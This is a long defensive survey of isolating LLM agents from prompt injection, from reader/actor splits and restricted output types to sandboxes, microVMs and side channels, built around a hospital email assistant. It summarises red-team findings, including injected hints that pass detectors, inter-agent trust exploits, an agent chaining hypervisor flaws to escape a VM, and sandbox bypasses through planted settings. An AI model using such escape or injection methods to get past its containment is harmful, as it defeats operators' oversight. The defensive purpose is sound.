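- Two agents, one reading the mail and the other holding the mail tool, fell to two attacks, or 0.31%. The first agent passed on free text.
- Two agents with structured output between them resisted all 649.

The split evidently stopped most of these attacks. The difference between two successes and none is too small to show that the structured output added anything. Even zero successes in 649 independent trials is compatible with a true success rate of almost 0.5%. The comparison also favours the new designs, because Cheng and Tsao chose the 649 attacks because they had succeeded against the single agent. Models vary from run to run, so some of these attacks might have failed on a second try against the same agent.

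In the design that resisted every attack, injected content still reached 63.7% of the reader's summaries. The structured fields included a free-text summary and a list of action items, where an attacker could conveniently put an instruction. A filter looked for email addresses, fragments of tool calls and typical injection phrases, but it only recorded what it found without blocking it.

The second agent therefore received hostile content in many cases and did not act on it. This result is encouraging, but the contestants had written their emails for an assistant that reads and sends mail itself. Cheng and Tsao did not test attacks written to remain in the summary and manipulate the second agent, and they acknowledge that such attacks could weaken the defence.

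### Over-trust in another instance's output

Many systems let the reader send a free-text summary because this is the easiest way to add a reader to an existing agent. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing multi-agent systems, includes a defence of this type. Its reader is told to summarise the content factually and ignore any instructions in it, and the actor reads the summary instead of the original. The defence assumes that the reader will do as it was told, but a successful injection would make it do something else.

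Anthropic warned that an agent may place extra trust in output from inside its own system, and *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) lists several ways to exploit that trust. A compromised agent can imitate the format of system messages, or write so much that the receiving agent's own instructions no longer fit into its input. Attacks passed between agents in messages succeeded 31% of the time.

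Misplaced trust can put a system at risk even when the input contains no hidden instruction. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a case in which a coordinating agent received two reports on an untrusted file. One subordinate agent had checked the file's structure without running it, while the other had used a riskier check. The coordinator treated the riskier check as authoritative and discounted the safer one. The file was harmless, but the same preference would have led the system to execute a poisoned file.

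Restricted types do not depend on the actor's judgement, because the controller enforces the limit before the actor sees anything.

### A separate instance for each application

Developers can also divide an assistant by app. *ISOLATEGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, gives each third-party app its own model instance, memory and process, which together form a "spoke". A central hub takes the user's request, chooses an app and passes it the data it needs.

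Spokes cannot contact each other directly. If the email app needs a file from the cloud drive, its spoke requests a file-retrieval function from the hub and is not told which app provides it. The hub returns the required message format and forwards the request once the user agrees. Ordinary programs, not models, pass these messages and check their format.

Wu and colleagues tested 1,598 attacks in which one app tried to control another or to steal data from an app or from the system's memory. Against a similar assistant without isolation, 20.2% succeeded. With isolation, an attack could reach another app or the hub's data only with the user's permission. The isolated system showed a permission request in 7.6% of the attacks, always with a warning. The study did not measure how users respond to these warnings, so it is unknown how many of those attacks would have succeeded.

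The isolation added less than 30% to the response time for 75.73% of the queries. The slowest queries were delayed much more, by 1.24 times the original response time at the 90th percentile and 1.80 times at the 95th. Most of the delay came from planning and from retrieving stored data, which the hub and each spoke did separately. The average response time rose from 19.5 to 21.4 seconds for queries that needed no app, and from 30.3 to 65.3 seconds for those that used several.

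On a sample of the queries, the isolated system cost about 1.85 times as much to run as the system without isolation. Its answers were about as accurate. The timings leave out the time users would take to respond to permission requests, because the test granted every permission automatically.

Wu and colleagues did not try to protect an app from the content it processes. A hostile email would still reach the same instance that sends mail, and only the user confirmation step would prevent a harmful reply. A designer who wants to stop prompt injection within the email app has to split the app again, into a reader and an actor.

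The hub can itself carry an attack from one app to another. Wu and colleagues had shown that a malicious ride-booking app could not use its own instructions to raise the fare that a competing app reported. *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) showed that such an app could inflate the reported fare through its output instead. The malicious app returned an instruction in its output, the app's own model repeated it, and the hub placed it in the input of a central model, which then reported an inflated fare for the competitor. Each app ran in its own process, but free text still passed from one instance to another.

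Li and colleagues designed ACE so that planning finishes before any app can contribute text. One model writes a short program from the user's request alone, without a list of the installed apps. A second stage finds an app for each step of the program and judges every app separately, so that one app's description cannot affect how another is judged. Software then runs the program, treats each app's output as data of a declared type, and never places that output in a model's prompt.

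In 1,054 test cases, the attack never caused a hostile app to run. The best combination of models completed 75.2% of the tasks, and most failures occurred when the system had to find the right app. The security result covers only attempts to trigger an unwanted app, so it does not show that the apps' answers were true.

### What the actor loses

An actor that never reads a text cannot reason about it, which seems to make some tasks impossible. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) tested this with software agents that repair bugs. An undefended agent fixed 61.2% of the bugs. The agent fixed none when the actor could neither see the bug reports nor receive messages from the reader.

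One answer is to let the reader do more of the reasoning and send its conclusions in a restricted form. Jacob and colleagues call this type-directed privilege separation. Their reader may send integers, other numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list, as well as references that the actor cannot open. They applied it to three tasks:

- A shopping agent has to judge products by their reviews, which anybody can write. The reader gives every review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for its relevance. The actor sees the median scores and the number of reviews.
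- A calendar agent arranges meetings by email. The reader turns the other person's messages into a list of time slots, and the actor compares them with the user's calendar.
- A programming agent fixes bugs that strangers report. The reader sends the category of the bug, the numbers of the suspicious files and the relevant lines. Another model, which has not seen the report, proposes three repairs, and a judge that has seen it returns only the number of the best one.

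Twin Agent is less strict. The reader sees everything the actor has done so far and sends it a short free-text hint for the next step. Access to this history lets the reader limit each hint to what the actor needs for that step. Hu and colleagues capped hints at 100 characters in two of their tests and 200 in the third. They also used a detector to block suspicious hints and reminded the actor not to treat a hint as a command.

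The table compares both designs with undefended agents. The last three rows cover agents that use office, banking and other tools.

| Design and task | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attacks successful, undefended | Attacks successful, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted types, shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Restricted types, calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
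| Restricted types, bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |
| Hints, bug fixing | 61.2% | 62.5% | 97.0% | 0% |
| Hints, AgentDojo tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% | 62.9% | 41.5% | 0.1% |
| Hints, DecodingTrust-Agent tests with GPT-5.2 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| Hints, DecodingTrust-Agent tests with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.7% | 93.3% | 26.7% | 3.3% |

Restricted types barely reduce performance when the actor needs only a score or a time. In bug fixing, where much of the useful information is in the wording of the report, the agent solved about a third fewer problems with them. Jacob and colleagues also needed a lot of testing to find suitable fields for that task, and another organisation would have to do the same for its own tasks.

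The zeros in the first three rows follow from the design, which gives the reader no way to send an instruction. They do not count attacks that work by deception. A seller who writes enough false reviews can move the median score, and a false bug report can send the programming agent to the wrong file.

The calendar agent may also have a gap that the test did not cover. It stores the other person's description of the meeting in the user's calendar by reference, and the actor reads that calendar when it arranges the next meeting. The actor would then read the other person's text directly, unless software hides the description.

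Hints preserved more of the agent's usefulness overall, but results varied between tasks. On AgentDojo's tasks involving the messaging service Slack, the completion rate fell from 90.5% to 66.7%. The agent with hints also cost about twice as much to run as a single agent in the bug-fixing test.

The security of hints is less certain. It depends on attackers being unable to write a short text that both gets past the detector and makes the actor do something harmful. Hu and colleagues tested this with an attack adapted to their design. They had a model write hostile hints and revise them for up to 100 rounds, then put the hints into bug reports with an order to copy them word for word. In a separate test of this step, the reader copied the hints every time. Hostile hints got past the detector in 57 of 232 tasks. In 11 of those 57, or 4.7% of all tasks, the actor carried out the harmful action.

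When Hu and colleagues ran those 11 tasks five more times each, no attack succeeded. The earlier successes therefore look random, but an attacker who can send more reports can keep trying. If every attempt independently had a 4.7% chance, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about half the time. The reader can also send the actor a hint at every step, which may add up to thousands of characters over a long task. Hu and colleagues did not test attacks that adapt over several hints because of the cost, and they offer no formal guarantee.

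Accepting the loss is reasonable for some tasks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, and they recommend building agents for narrower purposes. The hospital could make "other" one of its eight types of request. A patient's question about whether to stop a blood thinner before a dental operation would fall into this category, and the controller would pass the whole email to a nurse.

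The actor could also send the reader follow-up questions, such as whether the patient mentions an allergy, and accept only yes or no. Twenty such answers allow about a million combinations, so an attacker could use them to describe a patient falsely in many ways but not to write an instruction. The questions can be in free text because the reader has no tools. They should not contain private data if any of the reader's output will leave the hospital.

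The choice between restricted types and hints should depend on what the actor can do. A programming agent that works on a disposable copy of the code, and whose changes a person reviews, could reasonably use hints. The hospital's actor writes medical advice to patients without review, so it should receive only the type of request and the date.

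## Choosing between a process sandbox, a container and a virtual machine

Restricting what the reader may tell the actor helps only if an attacker cannot get around the restriction. A malicious PDF could take over the hospital's code runner. If the attacker's code can then reach the rest of the machine, it can read the proxy's passwords or rewrite the actor's input without fooling any model.

The main choices for a boundary are a process sandbox, a container, a container with a user-space kernel, a microVM and a full virtual machine. They differ mainly in which software handles a program's system calls, which are its requests to the kernel. Suppose the attacker's code makes a system call to open `/srv/keys/mail-token`, the file where the proxy keeps its mailbox token.

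Without a sandbox, container or virtual machine, the program gives the kernel the system call number and the memory address of the file's path. The kernel finds the file and checks whether the program's user account may read it. If the conversion software runs under the same account as the proxy, the kernel opens the file.

### Process sandboxes

A process sandbox leaves the program on the host's kernel and attaches rules that the program cannot remove. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, describe one for commands that agents run on a developer's computer. Sandlock starts a new process, attaches the rules and only then loads the untrusted program. When that program tries to open the token file, two features of the Linux kernel come into play:

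1. Seccomp, a filter for system calls, decides whether the process may make this type of call at all. Most programs need to open files, so the filter lets the call through. It cannot judge the path, because it sees only a memory address and not the text at that address.
2. Landlock, which enforces rules about paths, checks whether the file is in a directory that the sandbox may read. `/srv/keys` is not on the list, so the kernel refuses.

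Some decisions depend on details that a fixed rule cannot express, such as which page of a website the program requests. Sandlock passes the system calls involved to a supervisor, a program outside the sandbox. If the supervisor only checked a call and let it proceed, the kernel could act on a different value from the one checked, because another thread of the untrusted program can change the memory in between. Sandlock's supervisor therefore copies the destination of a network connection, checks the copy and makes the connection itself. Landlock still enforces the path rules and does not have this problem.

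Wang and Zheng trust the host's kernel, so Sandlock is not designed to stop attacks that exploit flaws in it. They also acknowledge that the kernel's own resource limits, which containers use, are stronger than Sandlock's against a program that deliberately tries to exhaust the machine. But Sandlock needs no administrator rights and starts in a few milliseconds, which suits an agent that runs dozens of short commands a minute.

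### Containers

The same path can refer to different files inside and outside a container, because the kernel gives each container its own namespaces, which are separate views of files, processes and network connections. When the attacker's code tries to open `/srv/keys/mail-token`, the kernel looks for it among the container's files. Nobody has put a token there, so the kernel returns an error saying that the file does not exist. Control groups, another kernel feature, limit how much memory and processor time the container can use.

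The attacker's system call still reaches the kernel shared by the host and all its containers, so one suitable flaw in that kernel can be enough to escape. The container runtime, usually runc, is another target, since it often has administrator rights on the host while it sets up the namespaces and starts the container. Amazon Web Services (AWS) does not consider containers a security boundary and does not use them to separate its customers, according to its bulletin on runc flaws, *CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565, CVE-2025-52881* (2025).

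### Containers with a user-space kernel

gVisor, which Google developed, places a second kernel between the container and the host. This user-space kernel is an ordinary program that carries out most of a container's system calls itself. When the attacker's code tries to open the token file, gVisor intercepts the call, searches its own record of the container's files and reports that the file does not exist. The host's kernel never receives the request. If the code opens a file that the operator has shared with the container, gVisor obtains it from the host with a call of its own.

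An attacker has to take over gVisor and then break the host's kernel using only the limited set of calls that gVisor may make. Because gVisor imitates Linux, some programs do not work in it, and programs that open many files can run much more slowly.

### MicroVMs

In a virtual machine, the attacker's code makes its system call to a guest kernel that serves only that machine. The guest kernel looks for the file on a virtual disk. If it needs data from the disk, it requests numbered blocks through a virtual device, and the virtual machine monitor, a program on the host, reads those blocks from a disk image. File paths never reach the host, so even an attacker who controls the guest kernel cannot request a host file by name.

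A microVM is a small, fast-starting virtual machine. Firecracker, AWS's virtual machine monitor, provides few virtual devices so that attackers have less code to exploit. It relies on KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines with the processor's help. A companion program, the jailer, confines Firecracker to a process sandbox on the host. Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many computers, can use Kata Containers to start each workload in its own small virtual machine. Kubernetes' *Kata Containers Isolation* describes this setup, which the operator enables by changing one configuration field.

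Ghosh's *Tracekit Box* (2026) runs each agent job in a Firecracker microVM with no network card. Three numbered channels connect it to the host, one for commands, one for outgoing connections and one for start-up settings. The system disk is read-only, and the software that prepares the work folder leaves out files that usually hold credentials. Ghosh treats everything inside the machine as hostile, including Tracekit's own helper program. The first version still runs Firecracker without the jailer, so it lacks a layer that a high-security deployment should have.

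### Full virtual machines

A full virtual machine handles the system call in the same way but imitates a more complete computer. Its monitor may be a general-purpose program such as QEMU, or part of the virtualisation software that comes with Windows or macOS. A component may need a full virtual machine if it runs Windows programs, uses a graphical desktop or requires hardware that a microVM does not offer. Each extra virtual device adds code that an attacker can try to exploit.

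With a shared folder, file paths cross the boundary again, because a program on the host has to open the files for the guest. Anthropic warns that this program must follow symbolic links, which are files that point to other files, before it checks whether a path is allowed. Otherwise a link inside the shared folder could lead to the mailbox token.

The table compares the five boundaries.

| Boundary | Software that answers the call | What an attacker has to defeat | What the operator has to trust |
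|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Host's kernel | The rules, the supervisor or the host's kernel | Host's kernel, launcher and supervisor |
| Container | Host's kernel | The configuration, the runtime or the host's kernel | Host's kernel and container runtime |
| Container with gVisor | gVisor | gVisor, then the host's kernel through a few calls | gVisor and a small part of the host's kernel |
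| MicroVM | Guest kernel | KVM, the monitor or host code that processes the guest's data; for a flaw in the monitor, usually the jailer too | KVM, a small monitor and the host's device code |
| Full virtual machine | Guest kernel | The hypervisor, a larger set of devices or the folder-sharing program | Hypervisor, a larger monitor and any shared-folder software |

Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, a guide for operators, rates the process sandbox as good and both gVisor and virtual machines as excellent when set up correctly. It gives containers no fixed rating because their strength depends on their settings. A virtual machine is not automatically safer than gVisor, according to the guide, because its security depends heavily on the hypervisor and its virtual devices.

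### A hardened container, setting by setting

The guide includes a strict configuration for Docker, the most widely used container software. The table applies its settings to the hospital's code runner.

| Setting | Effect on the code runner |
|---|---|
| `--cap-drop ALL` | Removes all capabilities, the separate powers into which Linux divides an administrator's rights, such as changing network settings |
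| `--security-opt no-new-privileges` | Stops a program from gaining rights by starting another program that normally runs as administrator |
| `--security-opt seccomp=...` | Applies a system-call filter; Docker's default filter blocks about 44 calls, and a custom one can block more |
| `--read-only` | Prevents changes to the container's own programs and system files |
| `--tmpfs` with `noexec`, `nosuid` and a size limit | Provides temporary space in memory that disappears when the container stops |
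| `--network none` | Removes direct connections and name lookups |
| `--memory 2g`, `--cpus 2`, `--pids-limit 100` | Stops a malicious attachment from using up the host's memory, processor time or process slots |
| `--user 1000:1000` | Runs the conversion software under an ordinary account instead of as administrator |
| `-v ...:ro` | Shares the folder with the attachment as read-only |

Some of these settings protect less than their names suggest. `noexec` stops the attacker from directly starting a program in the temporary folder, but an interpreter such as Python can still read and run a script there. The guide's configuration also shares a socket, a local communication endpoint, that lets the container reach a proxy on the host. Marking the socket read-only does not stop data from leaving through it. The code runner needs no outside connections, so the hospital should omit the socket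 and have the harness collect the converted text from the program's standard output.

Flaws in the Linux kernel show why several overlapping settings are useful. AWS's *"Dirty Frag" and other issues in Amazon Linux kernels* (2026) describes a group of flaws that gave attackers access to kernel memory. Whether an attacker could reach them depended partly on the capability to administer networks, which `--cap-drop ALL` removes. It also depended on whether ordinary users could create certain sockets or new user namespaces (where a program appears to have administrator rights). A custom seccomp filter can block the creation of both.

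User namespaces can also protect the host. For the runc flaws of November 2025, TechNadu's *Critical runC Flaws Expose Docker and Kubernetes to Container Escape, Fixes Available* relays a recommendation to enable them for every container, so that the container's administrator account maps to an account with no special rights on the host. Docker's `--userns-remap` option does this. The hospital should set up this mapping from outside the container and block the program inside from creating more user namespaces.

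### Settings that undo the boundary

A few mistakes can cancel most of this configuration:

- `--privileged` gives the container nearly all of the host's capabilities and access to its devices.
- Sharing Docker's control socket with the container allows code inside to start a new container with any of the host's folders.
- `--network host` and `--pid host` give the container the host's own view of the network or of running processes.
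- `seccomp=unconfined` turns off the system-call filter.
- A shared home or code folder may contain credentials, even if the container can only read it. Anthropic lists private keys, `.env` files and the login files of the large cloud providers among those to leave out.

An operator can also wrongly believe that a stronger boundary is in place. Docker uses gVisor only if the operator has installed it and selected it as the runtime. If the operator doesn't select it, the container may start normally with runc. Kubernetes behaves similarly when a workload's configuration does not name a sandboxed runtime, unless a cluster policy requires one. An automatic check inside each new container, for example of the reported kernel, would catch this error before the hospital sends the container any mail.

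Files that the untrusted program writes can be dangerous after it has stopped, for example if a trusted program later uses them as configuration. Trickest's *Why We Built a Slower Sandbox* describes a flaw, since fixed, in Claude Code's Linux sandbox that let malicious code plant settings inside the sandbox. The sandbox contained the code while it ran, but Claude Code later treated the settings as its own and ran commands from them with the host's privileges.

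### The record of patched flaws

Every type of boundary has had serious flaws. The table shows the month when the flaws or their fixes became public.

| Date | Software with the flaw | Boundary affected |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | runc | Containers |
| November 2025 | runc, three flaws | Containers |
| January 2026 | Firecracker's jailer | The second layer around microVMs |
| April 2026 | An optional device feature of Firecracker | MicroVMs that use the feature |
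| May 2026 | Linux kernel, several flaws | Process sandboxes and containers |
| October 2026 | Linux kernel's handling of guests' network traffic | Virtual machines on KVM |
| November 2026 | KVM on AMD processors | Hosts that let guests run their own virtual machines |

AWS's *CVE-2024-21626* (2024) told operators to update runc to fix a flaw, and further flaws required another update in November 2025. TechNadu reported no active exploitation of the later flaws.

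Kernel flaws affect more systems at once. AWS's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) describes the first of the May 2026 group, which let a local user gain further privileges. A later AWS bulletin (2026) lists seven Amazon Linux kernel series that had the flaw. An attacker who can reach such a flaw from a process sandbox or container may gain control of the host, whereas in a virtual machine the same flaw gives the attacker control of only the guest's kernel.

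Firecracker had two flaws in early 2026. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) describes a flaw in the jailer that could allow files on the host to be overwritten. The other flaw affected a device feature that operators have to turn on. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, an administrator inside the guest could crash Firecracker and, under additional conditions, might be able to run code on the host. AWS (2026) confirmed that this second flaw did not affect machines with the default setting.

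The October flaw, called PwnEscape, was more serious because it was in Linux itself and not in an optional feature. Security researcher Paulos Yibelo found it during a contest to break out of the hosting company Vercel's sandboxes, which Vercel ran. Gerke, in *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel*, traces the error to a 2008 version of Linux. According to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026), a guest could read the host's memory on Vercel's live service, but Yibelo ran code on the host only in the laboratory.

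The laboratory test ran Firecracker as root and without its jailer, which limits what a compromised Firecracker process can do. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* points out that operators should not run Firecracker this way. The jailer may help less against an attacker who can already change the host's memory, so operators should not treat it as a substitute for the patch. AWS reported that the flaw did not affect its EC2, Lambda and Fargate services.

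The flaw was in the path that carries a guest's network traffic to the host. A virtual machine without a network card, as in Ghosh's design, does not have that path. This is a strong reason to remove the code runner's network card instead of relying on a firewall to block its traffic.

In November, KBY Technologies' *KVM CVE-2026-99312* described another flaw in KVM. A guest on an AMD server could reach the host's memory if the host allowed nested virtualisation, which means running one virtual machine inside another. On 21 November, Debian's stable releases still lacked a fix. Root.cz's *Chyba v KVM na procesorech AMD* recommended turning nested virtualisation off until one arrived. A hospital that runs microVMs directly on its own servers does not need nested virtualisation.

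We can't rank the boundaries by these counts, because the counts depend on how hard researchers look at each piece of software. Searching for flaws has also become cheaper. According to Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud*, Yibelo's team found PwnEscape in three days with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and spent less than $700 on model queries, although people directed the work and checked the results. Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* reports that a run of kernel flaws found by AI had already weakened confidence in containers before the flaws in KVM raised similar doubts about virtual machines. I would still choose a virtual machine for hostile code, because an attacker who breaks the guest's kernel is still inside the virtual machine. But for a hospital, I would not rely on a design that is safe only if the virtual machine never fails.

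### Anthropic's three choices

Anthropic uses a different boundary for each of three products. In the chat service claude.ai, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with files that last for one session. The code never runs on the user's computer, so the boundary mainly protects Anthropic's systems and separates customers from each other. The drawback is that the agent cannot work directly with the user's local files.

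Claude Code needs those files, along with the developer's programs and settings. Anthropic limits its file and network access with a process sandbox, built with Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Sandboxed commands can change only the project folder, but they can read files elsewhere. The theft of cloud credentials in Anthropic's internal exercise shows the risk of broad read access. Another weakness is that a program outside the sandbox decides whether to enforce the restrictions on each command. A persuasive injected prompt or a tired user can lead that program to run a command unrestricted.

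Researchers also reported three flaws in code that Claude Code ran before the user had agreed to trust a project folder. In one case, a downloaded project could include a settings file with commands that Claude Code executed at start-up. Anthropic fixed these flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's agreement before reading the project's settings. The attacker did not need a kernel flaw, because the commands ran before any boundary was in place.

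Claude Cowork is for office workers, whom Anthropic does not expect to judge shell commands. It runs code in a full virtual machine on the user's computer, using Apple's virtualisation software on macOS and Microsoft's on Windows. The virtual machine can access only the folders that the user or the product shares with it, and the user's credentials stay outside it. Users can let the agent read a folder, change it, or change it without deleting anything.

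Anthropic first ran the whole agent inside this virtual machine, so no program outside had the authority to make an exception. But if the machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working. Anthropic then moved the agent's control loop outside and left only code execution inside. It considers the loss of security small because the virtual machine still restricts that code. The hospital has the same choice with its code runner and should also keep the harness outside, so that a crash during a conversion does not bring down the assistant.

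The virtual machine also hid the agent's activity from the security software that companies install on employees' computers. Anthropic offers event logs that administrators can collect afterwards, but the logs do not replace live monitoring.

Anthropic reports that gVisor, the hypervisors and the system-call filters held in all three products, while the software its own engineers wrote around them failed. The report dates from May 2026, before PwnEscape, so its finding that the isolation tools held now looks less reassuring. Ghosh's tests support the finding about custom software. Automated tests that fed malformed data to Tracekit Box's own proxy and message-handling code found nine issues, all of which Ghosh fixed.

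### Cloud services in 2026

An organisation can rent most of these isolation boundaries as services. For example, AWS Lambda MicroVMs run each user session or agent in its own Firecracker virtual machine, as InfoQ's *AWS Launches Lambda MicroVMs for Isolated Agent and User Code Execution* (2026) reports. The table compares four services and lists what a buyer should check.

| Service | Boundary | What to check |
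|---|---|---|
| Google's Agent Sandbox | gVisor | That each workload actually uses gVisor |
| Azure dynamic sessions | Virtual machine on Microsoft's Hyper-V | Which sessions can use the network |
| AWS Lambda MicroVMs | Firecracker microVM for each session | What the starting image contains |
| AWS Nitro Sandboxes | MicroVM for each workload, separated by AWS's Nitro hypervisor | Which of the two modes is on |

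The name of a service may not reveal its boundary. Agent Sandbox is also the name of an open-source Kubernetes project, whose documentation says that it uses ordinary containers by default, all sharing the host's kernel. Operators have to add gVisor or Kata Containers for stronger isolation. Google Cloud's *Isolate workloads by using GKE Sandbox* describes both gVisor and nested microVMs on Google's Kubernetes service, so the word "sandbox" doesn't identify the boundary there either. On Azure's Kubernetes service, sandboxed workloads run on Hyper-V and Kata Containers. Microsoft states that this limits the damage from a compromise to the workload's virtual machine, but a compromised workload can still affect anything it can reach with its credentials.

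AWS introduced Lambda MicroVMs in June 2026. They start from a snapshot, a saved copy of a running machine's memory and disk, so every machine started from the same snapshot begins with the same memory. AWS's *Run isolated sandboxes with full lifecycle control* warns that programs may therefore need adjustment if they create unique content while starting up. If the hospital created a secret key before taking the snapshot, every code runner would hold that key. A session can last up to eight hours and keeps its memory when it pauses, so the hospital would also have to end the session after each attachment.

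The same service can run one part of an agent. AWS's *Using Lambda MicroVMs as a sandbox for Claude Managed Agents* describes a setup in which Anthropic runs the model and the agent's loop, while tool calls run in a microVM that the customer controls. This resembles the later version of Cowork, except that the two parts also belong to different companies.

Nitro Sandboxes, which followed in November 2026, give individual container workloads their own kernel on a rented server. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes to Give Containers Their Own VM*, explains that each sandbox runs beside the rented server on the Nitro hypervisor, rather than as a virtual machine nested inside it. An isolated mode protects the server and its other workloads from a compromised sandbox. A confidential mode also protects the sandbox from the server's administrators, and lets the sandbox prove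 which software it is running before it receives any secrets. The confidential mode would suit the hospital's credential proxy, which mainly needs protection from its surroundings.

InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) notes that Nitro sandboxes cannot use a graphics processor directly. The hospital could put its code runner in one, but it would have to run any large model of its own elsewhere.

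Customers cannot inspect most of the software behind such services. Ali Saidi of AWS writes that the company plans to let outsiders review the source code and mathematical proofs of its Nitro Isolation Engine, the component that isolates virtual machines from each other. The proofs could be stronger evidence than years without a known escape, but only for the code and properties they cover.

### Boundaries for the hospital assistant

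An attacker who escapes from a component gains control of its host and every other component on that host. The hospital therefore has to decide how to confine each component and which components may share a kernel.

The code runner needs the strongest boundary because the hospital should assume that the runner will execute an attacker's code. Using a new microVM with no network card for each attachment leaves that code little to reach. A process sandbox around the conversion software inside the microVM would add another obstacle with little overhead.

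The reader component runs no outside code, but it decodes email, and a flaw in the decoding software could let an attacker take over the process. The actor accepts only a request type and a date from the reader, but an attacker who escaped from the reader's container into the actor's could ignore that limit and write any reply, so the two must not share a kernel. gVisor makes such an escape harder, and running each container in its own virtual machine prevents an escape from one from immediately exposing the other.

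Compromising the credential proxy would do the most damage, because it holds the passwords. The proxy also handles a small amount of untrusted input, because it reads the sender's address on every email. The code that reads these addresses should be as short as possible and run in its own process sandbox, without access to the passwords. The proxy should pass on attachments without opening them.

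The last column gives the weakest alternative that would still be reasonable if the hospital cannot use its first choice.

| Component | What an attacker can send it | Boundary | Weakest reasonable alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code runner | Files that may run hostile code | New microVM for each attachment, without a network card | New gVisor container for each attachment, on a host with no other component |
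| Reader | The text of the email | New gVisor container for each case, in a virtual machine used only for readers | Hardened container for each case, in the same kind of virtual machine |
| Actor | A request type, a date and text in patient records | New hardened container for each case, in a virtual machine used only for actors | New gVisor container for each case, on a host without readers or code runners |
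| Credential proxy | Senders' addresses and a short list of fixed requests | Its own virtual machine, with a process sandbox around the code that reads addresses | Its own virtual machine without the inner sandbox |
| Log | Entries from the proxy | Its own virtual machine, with no shared folders | A logging service under a separate administrator account |

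## When to use separate machines

If an attacker breaks out of the code runner's microVM, the damage depends on what else runs on the same server. If the credential proxy runs there, the attacker could read its memory and take its passwords, however carefully the hospital had set up the other virtual machines. Putting the proxy on a second server would force the attacker to attack it over the network, where it accepts only a short list of requests.

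Two physical machines share no kernel or hypervisor, so an attacker can't use a flaw like PwnEscape to move from one to the other. They also share no processor caches or accelerator memory, which one program can sometimes use to learn about another without escaping its container or virtual machine. An air gap, meaning no network connection to the outside, also removes the usual route for sending out stolen data.

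Agents have made escapes more likely. Trickest, which sells sandboxes on separate cloud machines, cites research by the security company Trail of Bits in which an agent combined flaws in QEMU, KVM and networking code to escape from a Linux virtual machine. Patches did not stop the agent, because it kept finding previously unknown flaws. Against Firecracker, it crashed the host but did not escape.

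### What neighbours on one processor can learn

A side channel reveals a secret through an indirect effect, such as the time an operation takes. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* describes a program that checks a password one character at a time and stops at the first mistake. A guess that starts correctly takes slightly longer to fail, so an attacker who can time the responses can find the characters one by one. For a password of eight lower-case letters, that takes at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses, compared with up to 26⁸, or about 209 billion, without the timing.

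Processors leak information in a similar way through their caches, which are small, fast memories for recently used data. If a neighbour's activity pushes a program's data out of a cache, the program's next read of that data takes longer, and the delay reveals something about what the neighbour did. Processors also start some instructions before determining whether the program needs them. If it doesn't, the processor discards the results, but the data it fetched can stay in the cache, where an attacker may be able to detect it.

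In *Rain*, Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues showed that such an attack can work in a busy commercial cloud, which many engineers had doubted. With permission from Google and AWS, they rented virtual machines as ordinary customers and attacked other machines of their own. On Google's cloud, they stole a web server's private key from a neighbouring virtual machine. The whole attack took 15 hours on average, and neither company's monitoring detected it.

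The attack combined two weaknesses that each seemed harmless alone. The first let the attacker make the hypervisor briefly load memory of their choice into a core's cache. The second, known since 2018 and present only in older Intel processors, let the attacker read that cache from the same core. Giving every customer separate cores would not have prevented this, because the hypervisor ran on the attacker's core. On AWS, the same method exposed only non-sensitive data, because AWS keeps customers' memory out of the hypervisor's reach. Both companies have since removed the first weakness.

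AWS gives a fixed-performance instance (a standard rented virtual machine) its own physical cores and memory for as long as it runs. With one old exception, instances do not share level 1 or level 2 caches, the caches closest to the core. Some instances share parts of the larger level 3 cache, but not at the same time. A customer can avoid this sharing by choosing a large enough instance, which is half the largest size on a typical server with two Intel processors.

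Cheaper "burstable" instances may use the same core at different times, and AWS clears the core's state between them. A hospital that keeps its database password in a cloud instance should pay for a fixed-performance instance, which doesn't share its cores with other instances.

These rules apply only between instances. If the hospital runs several microVMs in one instance or on its own server, it has to assign the cores itself.

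Researchers also keep finding new leaks. *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (2025) reports four, including one on an AMD processor that let one virtual machine infer the contents of another's memory bit by bit if the data was in the cache. A separate machine protects against leaks of this kind before anyone discovers them.

### From a cloud instance to an air gap

The table lists five arrangements, from the least separation to the most.

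| Arrangement | Threat it removes | Threat that remains |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud instance for each sandbox | Escape through a kernel that several sandboxes share | Hypervisor flaws and leaks between instances on one server |
| A dedicated host | Attacks by other customers on the same server | Attacks between the organisation's own instances there |
| A separate account and network | Misuse of one account's administrator rights against the other | Services and credentials that both accounts use |
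| An on-premises machine | Attacks through the cloud provider or its other customers | The organisation's own network and staff, and late security updates |
| An air-gapped site | Remote control and theft over a network | Hostile files, and people who carry data in or out |

Trickest uses the first arrangement and never reuses an instance for another sandbox. An instance takes seconds to start, so the company keeps blank ones running in advance and pays for them while they are idle. It acknowledges that two instances may still share a physical server.

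A dedicated host is a physical server that the provider reserves for one customer. This keeps other customers' virtual machines off the server, but it does not strengthen the hypervisor. AWS and Google told Hertogh and colleagues that their dedicated and shared servers use the same hardware and software, and differ only in which customers' virtual machines they run.

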